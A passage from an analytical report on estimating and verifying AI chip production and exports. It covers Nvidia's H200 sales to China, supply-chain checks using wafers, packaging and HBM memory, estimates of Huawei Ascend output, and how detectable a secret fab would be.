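ChinaTalk's total leaves out the H200, which was still waiting for approval. The US government agreed in December 2025 to allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 it began to review license applications individually. Nvidia had shipped none to China by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*, reported the first deliveries in August.

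Nvidia said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its data-center revenue for the quarter ending July 26. That revenue was $89.0 billion (Nvidia, 2026), so the shipments were worth less than $890 million. These sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter ending October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said in November that the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans for more.

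At Epoch AI's 2025 price range of $22,000–30,000, the $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 109,000 H200s. The previous quarter adds at most 40,000, so the licensed total is about 80,000 to 150,000 chips, each counted as one H100e. This brings China's legal imports to between 540,000 and 610,000 H100e, before allowing for errors in the older figures. The number of H200s could be lower if Nvidia charged more in 2026, when memory was much more expensive.

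Grunewald estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China, but that was six days before Kress gave the $2.4 billion figure. The estimate may be too low, or Chinese customers may have bought chips that hadn't yet crossed the border.

At $25,000 each, the 600,000 H200s reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong would cost $15 billion, more than four times all the licensed sales that Nvidia has disclosed. Nvidia therefore can't have recorded most of them as licensed sales to China. If it still owned them, they would appear in its inventory at cost, perhaps $4 billion of the $31.6 billion it held in July, and an analyst who looked only at revenue would miss them. The report could also be wrong, and the public accounts aren't enough to tell.

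### What access to private records would add

Epoch AI bases its estimates on public information and warns in its *FAQ* that they don't replace proprietary industry research. A verifier with access to Nvidia's order books wouldn't need to estimate prices or the split between models, because each order lists the model and quantity. The range of 1.1 to 1.4 million chips for the example quarter would shrink to a single number, apart from clerical errors. For Google and Amazon, purchase and delivery records would replace a long chain of assumptions. Inventory records would also show whether Nvidia still owned any chips in Hong Kong.

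Customs entries would provide a separate check on quantities and destinations. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that licensed H200s passed through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff. A verifier could match each U.S. import with an export, a license and an entry in Chinese customs records. If the declared value equals the sale price, $2.4 billion in sales should have produced $600 million in tariffs.

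Customer lists would help most with locating chips, if they cover the whole supply chain. Nvidia's list might end at a server maker or distributor, so the verifier would also need those companies' delivery records. A cloud company's records could then show which data center received the chips and who rents them.

Even with all these records, some errors would remain because chips spend time in transit, in warehouses and waiting for installation. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave's delay between buying chips and using them fell from a full quarter in early 2025 to about five weeks at the end of the year. Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, or about $40 billion every five weeks. A verifier who compared sales with installed chips on the same date could mistake that delay for a large shortfall.

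The records could also be incomplete or false. A free replacement for a faulty chip may not appear in revenue, and the same chip can be counted twice if both its first sale and its resale are included. A buyer can give a false destination or move the chips after delivery, and customs officers who see only the paperwork won't know. The agreement may not cover small chip designers. Even perfect sales records wouldn't include chips that a factory made but never invoiced, although making them would still have used wafers, memory and packaging.

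## Checking the count against wafers, packaging and memory

Counting the wafers, packaging capacity and memory that go into AI chips can reveal production that is missing from sales records. It also sets an upper limit on plausible sales estimates, because designers can't sell more chips than the parts allow. Most of the evidence comes from TSMC and the memory makers, so a designer could hide a large number of chips only if their records were false as well as its own. The method covers only production, so it can't show which country received the chips.

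### From parts to chips

The number of chips that a supply of parts can make is the smallest of these three results:

- From wafers: wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip
- From packaging: packaging wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield
- From memory: memory stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip

Packaging wafers carry the wiring that connects the processor to its memory. Packaging yield appears in all three lines because when a package fails, its dies and memory are lost too. The scarcest part limits how many chips can be made, so doubling the supply of processor wafers would not increase output if the memory had already run out.

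Nvidia's B200, for example, has two dies of about 800 square millimeters each. Epoch AI assumes that the outer 3 millimeters of a wafer are unusable, which leaves 85 times the area of one die. Rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle, however, and a standard approximation gives 62 whole dies. Epoch AI puts the die yield at 40–70%, most likely 60%, and the packaging yield at 65–95%. With yields of 60% and 90%, 10,000 wafers make 167,400 chips:

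10,000 × 62 × 0.60 × 0.90 ÷ 2 = 167,400

| Die yield | Packaging yield | B200s from 10,000 wafers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 90% | 167,400 | |
| 50% | 90% | 139,500 | −17% |
| 70% | 90% | 195,300 | +17% |
| 60% | 80% | 148,800 | −11% |

Epoch AI's worst yields together give 81,000 chips and its best give 206,000, so an analyst who knew the exact number of wafers could still be wrong by a factor of two. Packaging yield has since become less of a problem. TSMC's exceeded 98% by May 2026, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

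Each B200 also needs 192 gigabytes of memory. At Epoch AI's central price of $15 per gigabyte, that costs $2,880, or $3,200 per working chip after packaging losses. The 167,400 chips would need $536 million of memory. If Nvidia could buy only $400 million worth, it could make no more than 125,000 chips, even with a better die yield.

### Epoch AI's component study

Epoch AI has compared the parts that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used in 2024 and 2025 with the world's supply. Its methodology uses a different source for each part:

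- Wafers: TSMC reports its wafer revenue for each generation of manufacturing technology. Epoch AI divides this by an estimated price, about $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer, and assumes that TSMC has 90% of world capacity. For the last quarter of 2025, the method gives 400,000 such wafers from TSMC, while SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000.
- Packaging: TSMC doesn't disclose its capacity, so Epoch AI relies on industry reports. They put it at 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000–75,000 a year later. Epoch AI assumes steady growth in between.
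- Memory: Micron put the world market for high-bandwidth memory at about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Epoch AI estimates each quarter's share of those totals by dividing a supplier's memory revenue by its share of the market.

To estimate the parts that designers used, Epoch AI starts from its chip sales estimates, applies the formulas in reverse, and then makes two corrections.

One correction accounts for the delay between using a part and selling the chip. Epoch AI assumes eight weeks for packaging and memory and ten weeks for wafers. The wafer figure is uncertain. An earlier version of the study used 16 weeks, and the FAQ gives 12. Packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, so moving the 12-month window for counting supply back by eight weeks lowers the relevant packaging supply by about a tenth.

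The other correction adds chips that designers had made or started but not sold. In January 2026, Nvidia held inventory that had cost it $21.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates how much of this was spent on AI chips and divides it by the manufacturing cost per chip. Epoch AI assumes that about 70% of the unfinished chips had reached packaging. The correction also covers about 700,000 finished H200s in stock and 600,000–700,000 H20s that Nvidia wrote off after the April 2025 export ban. Without this correction, the parts for at least 1.3 million chips would be unaccounted for. The H20 figure supports the cost estimates, because dividing Nvidia's $1.9 billion write-down by the estimated cost of an H20 gives about the same number of chips as independent reports give.

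According to the first version, the four designers used over 90% of the world's packaging and memory supply in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. The later methodology gives about 87% for packaging, 90% for memory and 10% for wafers.

### Why packaging and memory give tighter limits

The difference between those shares matters because the unused share of a part is the room for error in a count checked against that part. The table shows how many B200s the world could have made, at yields of 60% and 90%, if all the supply in the study's first version had gone into that chip. It assumes about 15 packages per packaging wafer, a rough estimate based on the area of the dies and memory stacks.

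| Part | World supply for 2025 chips | B200s it could make |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers | 3.2–3.5 million | 54–59 million |
| Packaging wafers | 580,000–625,000 | 7.8–8.4 million |
| Memory | $31.6 billion | 9.9 million |

The number of wafers alone would give a ceiling about seven times too high, because most advanced wafers become processors for phones, computers and other products. Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably uses more 3-nanometer wafers than all four AI designers combined. One percent of the advanced wafers would be enough for about 560,000 B200s, and the estimate of the wafer supply is uncertain by much more than 1%. Epoch AI puts the price of a 3-nanometer wafer at $17,000 to $22,000. Using the lowest price raises the estimated number of those wafers by 18%, and using the highest lowers it by 9%.

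High-bandwidth memory and CoWoS packaging, by contrast, go almost entirely into AI chips, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out. A hidden program would have to buy them in a market with few other customers.

Memory replaced packaging as the scarcer input during 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98–99% of packaging capacity in the winter of 2024–25, but 83–86% in the following quarters. Their share of memory rose from about two-thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. An analyst can't simply apply each quarter's ceiling to that quarter's production, because a company can store memory and package it later. The ceilings are more reliable for a running total that includes stockpiles.

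### The leftover supply

Epoch AI uses a row called "Other" for all the supply it can't attribute to the four designers. For 2025, this row contains about 13% of packaging capacity (84,000 wafers) and 10% of memory ($3.5 billion). Either would be enough for about 1.1 million B200s, or 2.8 million H100e. That is more than China's entire estimated stock at the end of 2025, so the row could include the supply for a large hidden program.

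Much of the row has ordinary explanations. Meta, Microsoft, Huawei, Cambricon and other designers that Epoch AI doesn't track also use some of these parts. Some packaging lines stood idle, and suppliers and manufacturing partners held stocks. The rest is error in the model. Epoch AI calculates almost no chance that the four designers' demand exceeded the packaging supply in 2025, and about a 5% chance that it exceeded the memory supply. The leftover is therefore probably real, but the calculation doesn't show who used it.

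Chinese stockpiling showed up in this row in the last quarter of 2024, when the leftover memory came to about $2.65 billion, more than a third of world supply. Chinese companies were buying ahead of new US export controls, and SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung sent them 7 million stacks in December alone. Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3–1.7 billion, at least half of the leftover. The following quarter, the leftover fell to about $940 million. But analysts already knew about the stockpiling from other reports. From the total alone, they would have seen an unusually large gap without knowing whether it came from China, a new American designer or a mistake in the market estimate.

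The row also depends on the sales estimates it should help check. If Nvidia made 10% more chips in 2025 than Epoch AI estimates, the packaging leftover would shrink from 13% to about 7%. Memory limits this correction to 14%, because above that the four designers would have needed more memory than the world produced. Packaging sets a looser limit of 22%. If the component study has the same 15% shortfall for Blackwell as the sales model, Nvidia's ordinary production could account for most of the leftover memory.

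Other analysts' figures also suggest a smaller row. The market research firm TrendForce estimates that the four designers used 95% of memory by value, which would halve the leftover. JP Morgan attributes 96,000 packaging wafers to Broadcom in 2025, compared with Epoch AI's 81,000 for Google's TPUs, although JP Morgan's figure may include wafers for Broadcom's other customers. The two estimates for AMD differ by only 3,000 wafers. This agreement is reassuring, but analysts who rely on the same industry rumors can make the same mistakes.

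A verifier with access to private records could split the row by customer. TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could supply most of the necessary records, and the verifier could compare each customer's deliveries with the chips it declared. A B200 holds eight memory stacks, so a customer that received 8 million stacks and declared 900,000 B200s would have to account for the other 800,000 stacks, minus any lost in packaging. They might be in a warehouse, which inspectors could visit.

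### Changes in 2026

Packaging has begun to spread beyond TSMC. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reports that the shortage has sent customers to the packaging companies SPIL and Amkor and to Intel, which has its own technology, EMIB. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU have both adopted EMIB to some extent, and that Nvidia hired Amkor to package H200s for China. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in July that the company welcomed more suppliers (Liu, 2026, *TSMC welcomes EMIB relief as MediaTek pressure eases*).

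This weakens the check in two ways. Total packaging capacity is now larger than TSMC's, so a ceiling based on TSMC alone is too low. An analyst who wrongly assumes that TSMC packaged every TPU will also overestimate how much of TSMC's capacity was used and underestimate how much was left.

TSMC's own capacity is also harder to estimate while it is growing so quickly. For the end of 2026, Epoch AI uses a range of 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month, while AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, gives about 130,000. That is about 30,000 wafers above the middle of Epoch AI's range, enough for about 400,000 B200-sized packages a month. For 2027, Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of at least 200,000 wafers a month.

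New memory makers create a similar problem. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reports that the Chinese company CXMT has begun making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory used in the B200. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reported in October that CXMT would go ahead with production even though as few as 20% of its memory chips were usable. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) puts the usable share at 20–30%, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix.

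*China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume by late November. But Huawei was already shipping its own without naming the manufacturer. The accounts of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron won't include memory made in China, so this check will become less useful for Chinese chips as China makes more of the memory itself.

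Measuring memory in dollars has also become riskier. At $15 per gigabyte, $35 billion buys enough memory for 10.9 million B200s, but at $20 it buys enough for only 8.2 million. Chiam and colleagues expect buyers to pay more for additional memory, especially in 2027 contracts. An analyst who used last year's price would then overestimate the number of chips. Counting stacks or gigabytes avoids this problem, but suppliers would have to provide those figures.

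Wafers are becoming a better check. Nvidia, Google and Amazon are all moving to TSMC's 3-nanometer technology, and Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares include networking chips and the ordinary processors in AI servers, so the share for AI chips alone is lower. In September, TSMC was still short of 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and packaging capacity (Chen 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). While the shortage lasts, anyone making a large batch of undeclared chips at TSMC will have to take capacity from a waiting customer.

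## Estimating production inside a country that does not cooperate

Huawei is privately owned and doesn't publish its chip sales. Its manufacturer, SMIC, publishes accounts but doesn't say how many AI chips it makes. Outsiders therefore start from the machines, wafers, working dies and memory the two companies need. Each of these sets an upper limit on the number of chips. Company filings and tenders can add a lower limit, because they record chips that someone made or bought.

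### Tools and fab capacity

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, and exposes a layer several times to get finer patterns. According to the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), one ASML model that China could still buy is fully capable of 7-nanometer work.

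The number of lithography machines limits the number of wafers a country can produce. If a machine makes 200 exposures an hour, runs 80% of the time and has to expose each wafer 35 times, it can finish about 3,300 wafers a month, so 14 machines could handle 45,000. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC could produce 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometers and below by the end of 2025. They expect 60,000 a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. Chinese fabs almost certainly own far more than 14 suitable machines, though many of those machines make other products, so the machine count gives only a loose upper limit on production.

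Spending on equipment gives an earlier warning of growth. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. They believe Huawei is equipping its own fabs, which could together outproduce SMIC. But Chinese companies also stockpile tools before new controls take effect, so a purchase may not add capacity for a year or more.

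Import records will become less useful as China makes more of its own machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that a Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion DUV machines, the type needed for this work. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, compared with 130 at ASML. Five machines that performed like the one in the example would add about 16,000 wafers a month, more than a quarter of SMIC's estimated 2026 capacity. But fabs are still testing the new machines on 28-nanometer chips, which are much easier to make. Another Chinese toolmaker, SMEE, says it buys over 90% of the key components for its wafer lithography systems in China, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

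EUV is further away. China's prototype machine had made no chips by August 2026, according to James. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) describes a light source from a Shanghai start-up that is three to five years from mass production. ASML's commercial sources are more than ten times as powerful.

Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at 5–7 nanometers until at least 2030. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips. The next process, N+4, should increase that density by about 20%. Transistor density limits how powerful each chip can be, but not how many chips SMIC can make.

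### Yield

Reports of SMIC's yield vary widely. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) cites estimates of 5% to 20% for Ascend chips. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* describes a SemiAnalysis scenario with a yield just below 50%. Part of the gap may depend on whether a source counts dies that can be sold with their faulty parts switched off. Yields also tend to rise as a fab gains experience, so a report from 2024 may not apply to 2026.

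The size of the die matters too, since a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, then:

Yield = e^(−defects per square centimeter × die area in square centimeters)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimeter Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies 0.26 defects per square centimeter. The table applies the same defect rate to Huawei's AI chips, which each contain two dies.

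| Die | Area (mm²) | Dies per wafer | Yield | Working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone chip | 137 | 440 | 70% | 308 |
| Ascend 950 (2026) | about 400 | 137 | 35% | 48 |
| Ascend 910C (2025) | about 665 | 77 | 18% | 14 |

A wafer of Ascend 950 dies therefore provides about three and a half times as many working dies as a wafer of 910C dies, even if SMIC's process hasn't improved. An analyst who used last year's number of working dies per wafer for the new chip would make a large error. The table also helps explain why SMIC has given much of its capacity to phone chips.

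### Dies from TSMC

Many of the dies that Huawei packages in China came from abroad, though the finished chips still count as domestic production. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. Epoch AI describes the purchase as roughly $500 million of 7-nanometer wafers, bought through an intermediary.

The two figures are compatible. At an assumed $10,000 per wafer, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, or 3.85 million dies before testing. A yield of 75% would leave 2.9 million working dies. Yields between 60% and 85% would leave 2.3 to 3.3 million, and uncertainty about the wafer price would widen the range further.

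Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 600,000 of the single-die 910B and 650,000 of the two-die 910C in 2024 and 2025. Those chips contain 1.9 million dies, and making them would have taken 2.4 million if a fifth were lost in packaging. TSMC's dies could therefore have supplied every Ascend made in those two years. IFP noted in October 2025 that every known teardown had found TSMC dies and Korean memory, and that China might not yet have made Ascend chips in volume by itself.

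Patel and colleagues, however, expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. If SMIC came close to that, Huawei finished the year with a large stock of dies and no memory for them. These dies don't count as chips yet, but they could become chips within months if Huawei got the memory.

### Stockpiled foreign memory

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, according to Patel and colleagues, who attribute 11.4 million of them to Samsung. A 910C needs eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million chips if none were lost in packaging.

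How much remained at the start of 2026 is less certain. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei and that a fifth of the memory is lost in packaging:

- Huawei's share: 13 million stacks × 16 gigabytes × 80% = 166 million gigabytes
- Used through 2025: (300,000 910Bs × 64 gigabytes + 610,000 910Cs × 128 gigabytes) ÷ 0.8 = 122 million gigabytes
- Left over: about 45 million gigabytes, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs

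The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either changes it a lot. Huawei had enough stacks left for 150,000 chips if it received 70% of them, and enough for 410,000 if it received 90%.

Smuggled memory adds to this supply. Epoch AI looked at two Samsung distributors alleged to have sold restricted memory to China, treated their unusually high revenue as coming from smuggling, and estimated the quantity by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. The estimated amount for 2025 would leave enough of the stockpile to make another 150,000 910Cs in 2026. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative, partly because the price is uncertain. At $30 per gigabyte, the quantity would be half as large.

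Prices show that memory is scarce. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a Shenzhen broker who said that the price of a unit of HBM3E had risen from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. Huawei raised its quoted price for the Ascend 950DT by 20–50% in two months, to more than $37,000, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). Epoch AI had assumed about $20,000, and dividing Huawei's revenue by that price would give nearly twice as many chips as dividing it by the new one.

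### Memory made in China

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. IFP estimated 275,000. Epoch AI later estimated that CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, could supply Huawei with enough memory for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. The smaller version of that chip needs only 96 gigabytes of memory.

Timing has a large effect on these forecasts. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to increase the wafers it devotes to high-bandwidth memory from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Multiplying 30,000 by 12 would greatly overestimate production in 2026, because CXMT would reach that rate only in December. Epoch AI accounts for this gradual increase and also allows five months for a memory wafer to become part of a finished chip. Together, the two corrections reduce its 2026 estimate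 of chips made with Chinese memory by a factor of four.

Even the reduced estimate now looks high, since Downing found no volume production in China as late as November. According to Stan, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship chip will depend largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory because Chinese manufacturers can't make enough. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei has a design with twice the density of data pins, but we can't infer production volume from a design.

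Huawei has also found a way around the shortage. Epoch AI believes that another version of the new chip, the 950PR, uses slower memory similar to the kind in phones, which CXMT already makes in large volumes. The 950PR can read 1.6 trillion bytes per second, compared with 4 trillion for the 950DT, so it is weaker at generating text. A count based only on high-bandwidth memory would miss the 950PR.

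### Filings, tenders and official statements

Chips from listed companies are much easier to count than Huawei's. Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that also uses SMIC, disclosed that it sold 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,000 small chips for devices outside data centers, which leaves about 110,000 of Cambricon's main AI chip, the Siyuan 590. Epoch AI estimates 25,000 for 2024 by working back from the growth rate in Cambricon's annual report.

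One customer's purchases provide a check on the 2024 figure. That customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, accounted for 79% of Cambricon's revenue that year, and press reports put ByteDance's purchases at about 20,000 chips, or 80% of 25,000. However, Cambricon sold about 13,900 more chips in 2024 than it made. Epoch AI assumes that the difference was small chips, but some could have been AI chips from existing stock. This uncertainty is still small compared with the uncertainty in any estimate for Huawei.

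Memory may become easier to count in the same way. SemiAnalysis' *China's CXMT is set to challenge DRAM* predicted that the memory maker CXMT would list its shares within months, which would require it to publish more about its business.

Data-center tenders can name the model and number of chips a buyer wants. An analyst can use them to set a minimum for sales after confirming delivery and removing canceled or repeated tenders. Tenders can't establish a maximum, because Huawei's own sites, such as its data center in Horinger, may never appear in one.

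Official statements are the hardest evidence to interpret. China's totals for national computing capacity combine domestic and foreign chips. The US Commerce Department said Huawei would make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025 but did not publish a calculation. Officials who defend export controls have reason to prefer a low figure, and Chinese officials who promote self-sufficiency have reason to prefer a high one.

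### The calculation for an Ascend chip

The formula from the component check also works for the Ascend 950DT, which contains two dies and four memory stacks. The table estimates how many of these chips Huawei could make in 2026. It excludes the old stockpile of foreign memory, because those 16-gigabyte stacks don't suit this chip. It also omits packaging capacity, because there is little public data on China's.

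| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC wafers for this chip | 30,000 | 100,000 | 240,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 137 | 137 | 137 |
| Die yield | 10% | 35% | 60% |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Memory stacks for Huawei | 0.5 million | 1.5 million | 4 million |
| **Chips the wafers allow** | 144,000 | 1.9 million | 8.9 million |
| **Chips the memory allows** | 88,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |

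The high wafer figure is 20,000 a month, the most Patel and colleagues think SMIC would need to set aside for Ascend dies. In the middle memory figure, Huawei gets 75% of the output that Patel and colleagues forecast for CXMT, the same share Epoch AI assumes. The low memory figure allows for CXMT's late start, and the high one allows for faster growth or more smuggling. The other low and high inputs are rough guesses.

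Memory supply limits production in all three columns. Replacing either the wafer figure or the die yield in the middle column with its low or high value leaves the estimate at 300,000. Varying the number of memory stacks in the same way gives estimates from 100,000 to 800,000. Die yield would limit production only if it fell below about 5.5%, so the long dispute over SMIC's yield matters less for the 2026 count than it appears.

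For the 950PR, which doesn't use these stacks, wafers and yield matter again. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.07 million Ascend 950s of both versions in 2026. At 48 working dies per wafer and a packaging yield of 80%, those chips would need about 56,000 wafers, or 9% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity for the year. The estimate is therefore plausible, though SMIC could have made several times as many.

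### Published estimates of Huawei's output

Epoch AI collected estimates from the press, the Commerce Department and the research firm Bernstein before settling on its own. 3DTested adds JP Morgan's counts of dies made in China. The table halves those counts, assuming that every die went into a two-die chip.

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | | 200,000 | |
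| Financial Times | 200,000 (910B only) | | |
| 36Kr | 400,000 (910B only) | | |
| Bernstein | 450,000 (910B only) | 700,000 | |
| JP Morgan | | 300,000–325,000 (Chinese dies) | 400,000–425,000 (Chinese dies) |
| Bloomberg | | 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |
| Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (Chinese memory only) |
| Epoch AI | 450,000 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
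| Wall Street Journal | | | 1.5 million |

Much of the spread between estimates comes from differences in what they count. Some cover a single Ascend model, while others cover the whole line. JP Morgan leaves out dies made by TSMC, and Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely in China.

The estimates still disagree after allowing for this. IFP converted five estimates for 2025 into a common unit of computing capacity, and the highest was 3.7 times the lowest. SemiAnalysis's figure was about 50% above Bloomberg's. Epoch AI adopted SemiAnalysis's estimate for the 910C as the most detailed one available, so its figure isn't independent evidence for the higher number.

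The 2026 estimates of 300,000 and 1.5 million measure different things, so they don't necessarily conflict. Epoch AI breaks its total down by the source of the memory. The capacities below count each Ascend 950 as 0.5 H100e and each 910C as 0.8.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile, stretched by smuggling in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
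| Ascend 950DT | High-bandwidth memory made in China | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory are close to the 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues forecast. Almost all of the difference between the totals comes from the stockpile, smuggling and the 950PR, which they didn't include.

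The number of chips nearly doubles from 2025 to 2026, but capacity rises by only about two-thirds from Epoch AI's 2025 figure of 530,000 H100e. The Ascend 950 has smaller dies than the 910C and a lower 8-bit rating in this conversion, so an analyst who assumed that Huawei's newest chip was its strongest would overestimate the total.

Nobody has tested these estimates against a disclosure like the one Nvidia made in 2025. Teardowns have confirmed that Huawei used foreign parts, but not how many. The Wall Street Journal's figure is what Huawei expected to ship, so its agreement with Epoch AI's estimate is encouraging but doesn't establish what Huawei delivered. The forecasts for Chinese memory have had the clearest test so far, and CXMT's delays suggest they were too high. If none of the 240,000 chips appeared in 2026, Epoch AI's total would fall to 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100e.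 A figure near 800,000 chips for 2025 fits the known supply of parts well. The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 is hard to reconcile with the stockpiles unless it excludes chips with foreign parts.

### The smaller Chinese makers

ChinaTalk estimates total domestic production at 904,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 560,000 to 1.1 million. Apart from Huawei, Alibaba's chip company T-Head has sold the most chips, about 470,000, but they amount to only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon is next by computing capacity, with 44,000 H100e from 170,000 chips, followed by Hygon with 27,000 H100e and Baidu's Kunlunxin with 26,000. Enflame, Iluvatar, MetaX, Moore Threads and Biren together add about 37,000.

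The interval extends further below the central estimate than above it. ChinaTalk attributes most of the uncertainty to the conversion into H100e, especially for Huawei, whose published specifications vary. The number of chips is also uncertain. ChinaTalk's count of 170,000 Cambricon chips is about a quarter higher than the 135,000 that Epoch AI derives for 2024 and 2025. The figures for several of the smaller companies run only to the middle of 2025, so they are probably too low by now.

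ChinaTalk's Huawei figures match Epoch AI's totals for 2024 and 2025, so they leave out 2026. Adding Epoch AI's 880,000 H100e for 2026 would raise domestic production to about 1.8 million H100e, before counting new chips from the smaller makers. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon alone aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. But Cambricon needs wafers from SMIC, which also has to supply Huawei and makers of phone chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Adding up every company's target could give a total higher than SMIC and the memory makers can support.

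### A wholly secret fab

All these estimates depend on analysts knowing which fabs exist. A government that wanted to evade an agreement might build one in secret.

Suppose the country wanted 500,000 H100e a year, slightly less than Huawei's estimated output in 2025. That would take 1 million chips like the Ascend 950. At the yields used above, the fab would have to process about 52,000 wafers a year, or 4,300 a month. That is a small volume for a fab, and under the earlier assumptions two lithography machines could handle it. Counting lithography machines wouldn't be enough to rule out production on this scale.

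Besides lithography machines, the fab would need machines to deposit, etch, clean, polish and inspect each layer, and a steady supply of spare parts, very pure chemicals and gases, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Foreign companies supply many of these, and inspectors could use their sales and service records to find a customer whose purchases don't match its declared production. As China replaces foreign suppliers, inspectors would need the records of Chinese toolmakers too.

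Making the memory would require a larger plant than making the processors. In Epoch AI's model for 2028, Huawei produces just under 1 million H100e with roughly 45,000 memory wafers a month, after allowing for the share that goes to other companies. Half that output would need about 23,000 memory wafers a month, five times the number of processor wafers. A secret program could avoid this by taking memory from a known factory, but that factory's records would show memory without matching chips. Slower memory would ease the problem but make the chip much less useful for inference.

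TSMC's first fab in Arizona shows roughly how long a fab takes to build and how many people it needs. TSMC planned it for 20,000 wafers a month and more than 1,600 employees, began construction in 2021 and started volume production in late 2024. A fab a quarter of that size would be cheaper, but it would still need a cleanroom, a water-treatment plant and probably tens of megawatts of continuous power. It would also need experienced engineers, who are scarce, and people may notice when they leave other companies. Three or four years is a reasonable guess for construction and the first useful production, and SMIC's reported yields suggest that good yields could take longer.

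Huawei's own fabs are the closest real case. Huawei worked through a network of related companies, but Patel and colleagues still identified its cleanrooms and estimated its spending from outside. A program costing billions of dollars a year can therefore be visible to outsiders. We can't tell from this case whether they would find every smaller program, because a fab that stayed secret wouldn't appear in the report. Finding the sites also didn't establish how many chips they make.

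A fab is harder to hide than a stock of finished chips. Chips in a warehouse need little power, few people and no further deliveries. A fab needs deliveries every week and leaves new evidence for as long as it runs. If inspectors had a 30% chance of finding it each year, they would have a 66% chance of finding it within three years. They would also have time to act before the fab had added much to the country's stock.

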